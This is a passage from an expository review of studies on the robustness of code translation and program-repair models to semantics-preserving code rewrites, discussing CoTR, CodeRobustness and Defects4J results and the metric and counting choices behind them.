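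The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They had larger relative drops than the other three, although they translated the original functions about as well. Wu and colleagues don't give a reason. Chance may have affected o3's result, because they had to run it at its default setting, where the same input can produce different outputs.

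Qwen3's large drop in Java came mostly from breaking a formatting rule, not from misunderstanding code. The prompt asked for a single static function with no enclosing class, because the test software expected that format. Qwen3 kept breaking this rule, and the other models didn't. Its Pass@1 was already far below theirs on unaltered functions, and worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. (The printed averages give a drop of 31%, not 38%, perhaps because Wu and colleagues averaged the drops for the five prompts.) A test can therefore reject a translation that would have worked elsewhere.

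### Low BLEU scores from capable models

Wu and colleagues also ran the six models on CodeRobustness, the benchmark Chen and colleagues used for their four attacks, which change names, delete subtrees and reorder tokens. This time the main score was BLEU. On unaltered functions, the large models scored between 17 and 29, while the older fine-tuned models averaged 79.

These low scores don't mean that the translations were bad. The older models had trained on this dataset and learned the style of its reference translations. The large models hadn't, so they often wrote the same program differently. The lowest score was o3's 16.79, below the roughly 18.5 that an untranslated copy of the input gets. Yet o3 passed the tests on 82% to 89% of CoTR's unaltered functions.

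Low scores after an attack don't show low robustness either, since the models started low. The relative drops, calculated here from the average scores, are mostly smaller for the large models:

| Attack | Six large language models | Older models, average |
|---|---|---|
| New function name | 10% to 29% | 10% |
| Deleted subtree | 26% to 47% | 56% |
| Depth-first order | 35% to 72% | 85% |
| Breadth-first order | 46% to 69% | 83% |

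Wu and colleagues conclude that the large models are more resilient to deleted and reordered code, but the evidence for this is weaker than the CoTR results. After the breadth-first attack, the large models scored between 8 and 13 BLEU and the older ones averaged 13. Both groups ended up with similarly low scores, so the older models' larger relative drop mainly reflects their higher starting scores.

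The result for new function names is also doubtful, because BLEU penalises a faithful translation that keeps the new name. Wu and colleagues recalculated the drops with CodeBLEU and Soft-EM, a score for how many characters match the reference. The large models looked more robust on both metrics than on BLEU, especially after a name change.

The three reasoning models did worse than the others on CoTR but had the smallest drops on both kinds of reordered code. Two of them, o3 and Qwen3, started with low scores, so they had less room to fall. But the third, Gemini, started at 28.92, the same score as Claude, and fell to 13.28 after the breadth-first attack, while Claude fell to 8.85. Reasoning models may be able to put scrambled code back in order before translating it. That wouldn't help with CoTR's rewrites, which are already valid programs.

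### Repairing bugs in rewritten programs

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, applied similar rewrites to programs with bugs. They reported that in earlier experiments, repair systems failed on altered versions of 20% to 35% of the bugs they could otherwise repair. They suspected that these results exaggerated the problem because many of the alterations were ones no developer would make.

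Their bugs come from Defects4J, a collection of 835 real bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. Unlike the repair data in the CodeAttack experiment, this code keeps its original names. Le-Cong and colleagues chose bugs that a change in a single place can fix, and altered the methods containing them with 18 operators. Two of these rename variables, seven rewrite expressions and nine restructure statements. Each alteration had to affect the buggy lines. They also ran the projects' tests to check that the altered program passed and failed the same ones as before, which shows that the bug was still there. This produced 1,098 altered versions of 220 bugs. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher numbers.)

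Le-Cong and colleagues first interviewed four senior developers to find out which changes were natural. Three of the four were unsure what "natural" meant for a code change. Based on the interviews, the researchers defined a change as unnatural if it makes the code less readable or breaks its coding conventions. Ten other developers then rated the altered programs, with five rating each program.

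At least four of the five raters considered 641 of the changes (58%) natural and 20% unnatural. The raters were divided on the rest. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Developers disliked restructured statements most, judging about 65% of them unnatural. In one case, four of five raters said that swapping the branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition made the code harder to read. CoTR makes the same kind of change, which Yang and colleagues had assumed preserves readability. When they asked five graduate students to rate a sample of CoTR's altered programs, readability averaged 3.55 out of 4, so the two groups of raters may have had different standards. CoTR's other rewrites are less controversial. Developers judged only 7% of the changes to expressions unnatural.

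Le-Cong and colleagues tested seven repair systems, two of which (InCoder and RepairLLaMA) build on larger language models. All seven are now outdated. Each system was given the bug's exact location and could propose up to 50 patches, or 10 for the two language models. The researchers ran the tests on each patch until one passed. Two of the researchers then checked by hand whether that patch really fixed the bug.

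| System | Bugs with a passing patch | Relative drop | Bugs with a correct patch | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaRepair | 29.9% → 29.1% | 3% | 13.7% → 12.3% | 10% |
| Recoder | 24.0% → 23.0% | 4% | 15.7% → 14.7% | 6% |
| SequenceR | 19.1% → 16.3% | 15% | 9.8% → 7.6% | 22% |
| SelfAPR | 26.5% → 23.1% | 13% | 14.7% → 12.0% | 18% |
| RewardRepair | 33.3% → 29.7% | 11% | 19.6% → 15.2% | 22% |
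| InCoder | 28.4% → 26.7% | 6% | 16.2% → 15.9% | 2% |
| RepairLLaMA | 42.6% → 40.0% | 6% | 33.3% → 27.1% | 19% |

These results cover only natural changes, which were available for 204 of the bugs. If a bug had five altered versions and the system repaired three of them, the bug counted as 0.6 of a repair.

In the table, more than half of AlphaRepair's patches that passed the tests were wrong when people checked them, as were about a fifth of RepairLLaMA's. For six of the seven systems, the drop is also larger for correct patches than for passing ones. Tests alone would have missed most of the damage to RepairLLaMA.

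### Changes that help the repair system

Le-Cong and colleagues also counted the bugs for which at least one natural change made the result better or worse. They ranked a correct patch highest, then a patch that only passed the tests, then a failure. Natural changes affected from 9% of the bugs for SequenceR to 29% for RepairLLaMA.

These changes made AlphaRepair's patches worse for 17 bugs and better for 16, and RepairLLaMA's worse for 35 and better for 27. If a harmless rewrite helps almost as often as it hurts, the system is unstable, but the rewrite is a weak attack.

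CoTR's translation results can't show such improvements, because it only rewrites functions that the model translated correctly. Some functions that failed at first might have passed with a different loop type. The drops for translation therefore include ordinary instability as well as real damage.

The 29% for RepairLLaMA also needs context, because a system can only get worse on bugs for which it started with a passing patch, and RepairLLaMA had the most of these. It did worse on at least one natural version of 35 of its 87 initially patched bugs (40%), compared with 13 of 39 (33%) for SequenceR. Measured this way, the gap between the most and least affected systems is much smaller than it is across all 204 bugs.

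Structure seems to matter more than names in repair too. Natural renamings changed the result for 7% to 22% of the bugs they applied to, depending on the system. The range was 10% to 38% for rewritten expressions and 11% to 44% for restructured statements, though only 18 bugs had natural changes of that last kind.

These figures show that renaming does affect repair systems when the code has ordinary names. They don't measure how much the numbered placeholders protected the models that CodeAttack tested, because Le-Cong and colleagues ran no version with placeholders.

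Unnatural changes made up 20% of all the changes but caused about 25% of the changed results. Including them in a test therefore makes repair systems look more fragile than they would be on code that people write.

### Why the two sets of results don't give a ranking

The ranges for the two tasks overlap. CoTR broke 14% to 47% of the older models' correct translations, and natural changes affected the repair of 9% to 29% of the bugs. But the experiments differ in almost every respect:

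| | Translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 200 functions, largely from contests | 204 bugs from open-source projects |
| Changes | Four kinds of structural rewrite, in all combinations | Natural changes only, about 80% of them renamings |
| Attempts | One translation | Up to 50 patches for most systems |
| Check | Five tests per function | The project's tests, then two people |
| Result for each item | Fails if any altered version fails | Average over the altered versions |

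Repair is harder to attack than translation when the repair system gets many attempts. If a change to the input moves the correct patch from first place to tenth, a system with 50 attempts still finds it. The same drop would make a translation fail, because only the first output counts.

How the results for the altered versions are combined matters even more. Suppose each altered version of a function has an independent 10% chance of failing. The average drop over versions is then 10%, but if one failure is enough to count the function as failed, a function with five versions fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

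The repair results allow both ways of counting. Averaged over versions, the systems lost 3% to 15% of their passing patches, which makes repair look sturdier than translation. Counting every bug with a passing patch for which at least one version led to a worse result, the range is 28% to 54%, and repair looks at least as fragile as translation. (The second count is a little too harsh, because it includes patches that still passed the tests but no longer fixed the bug properly.)

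A fairer comparison could use the contest functions for both tasks. A researcher could plant a bug in each Java function, apply the same rewrites to the faulty and correct versions, and have one model repair the faulty version and translate the correct one. The model would get one attempt at each task, and the same tests, written for each language, would check both outputs.

Comparing translation with repair would be most useful on newer models. Wu and colleagues tested six large language models on translating altered code, but not on repairing it. In their 2025 review of 45 studies, Asgari and colleagues recommend extending this kind of testing to repair, among other tasks, which suggests that few of the studies covered it.
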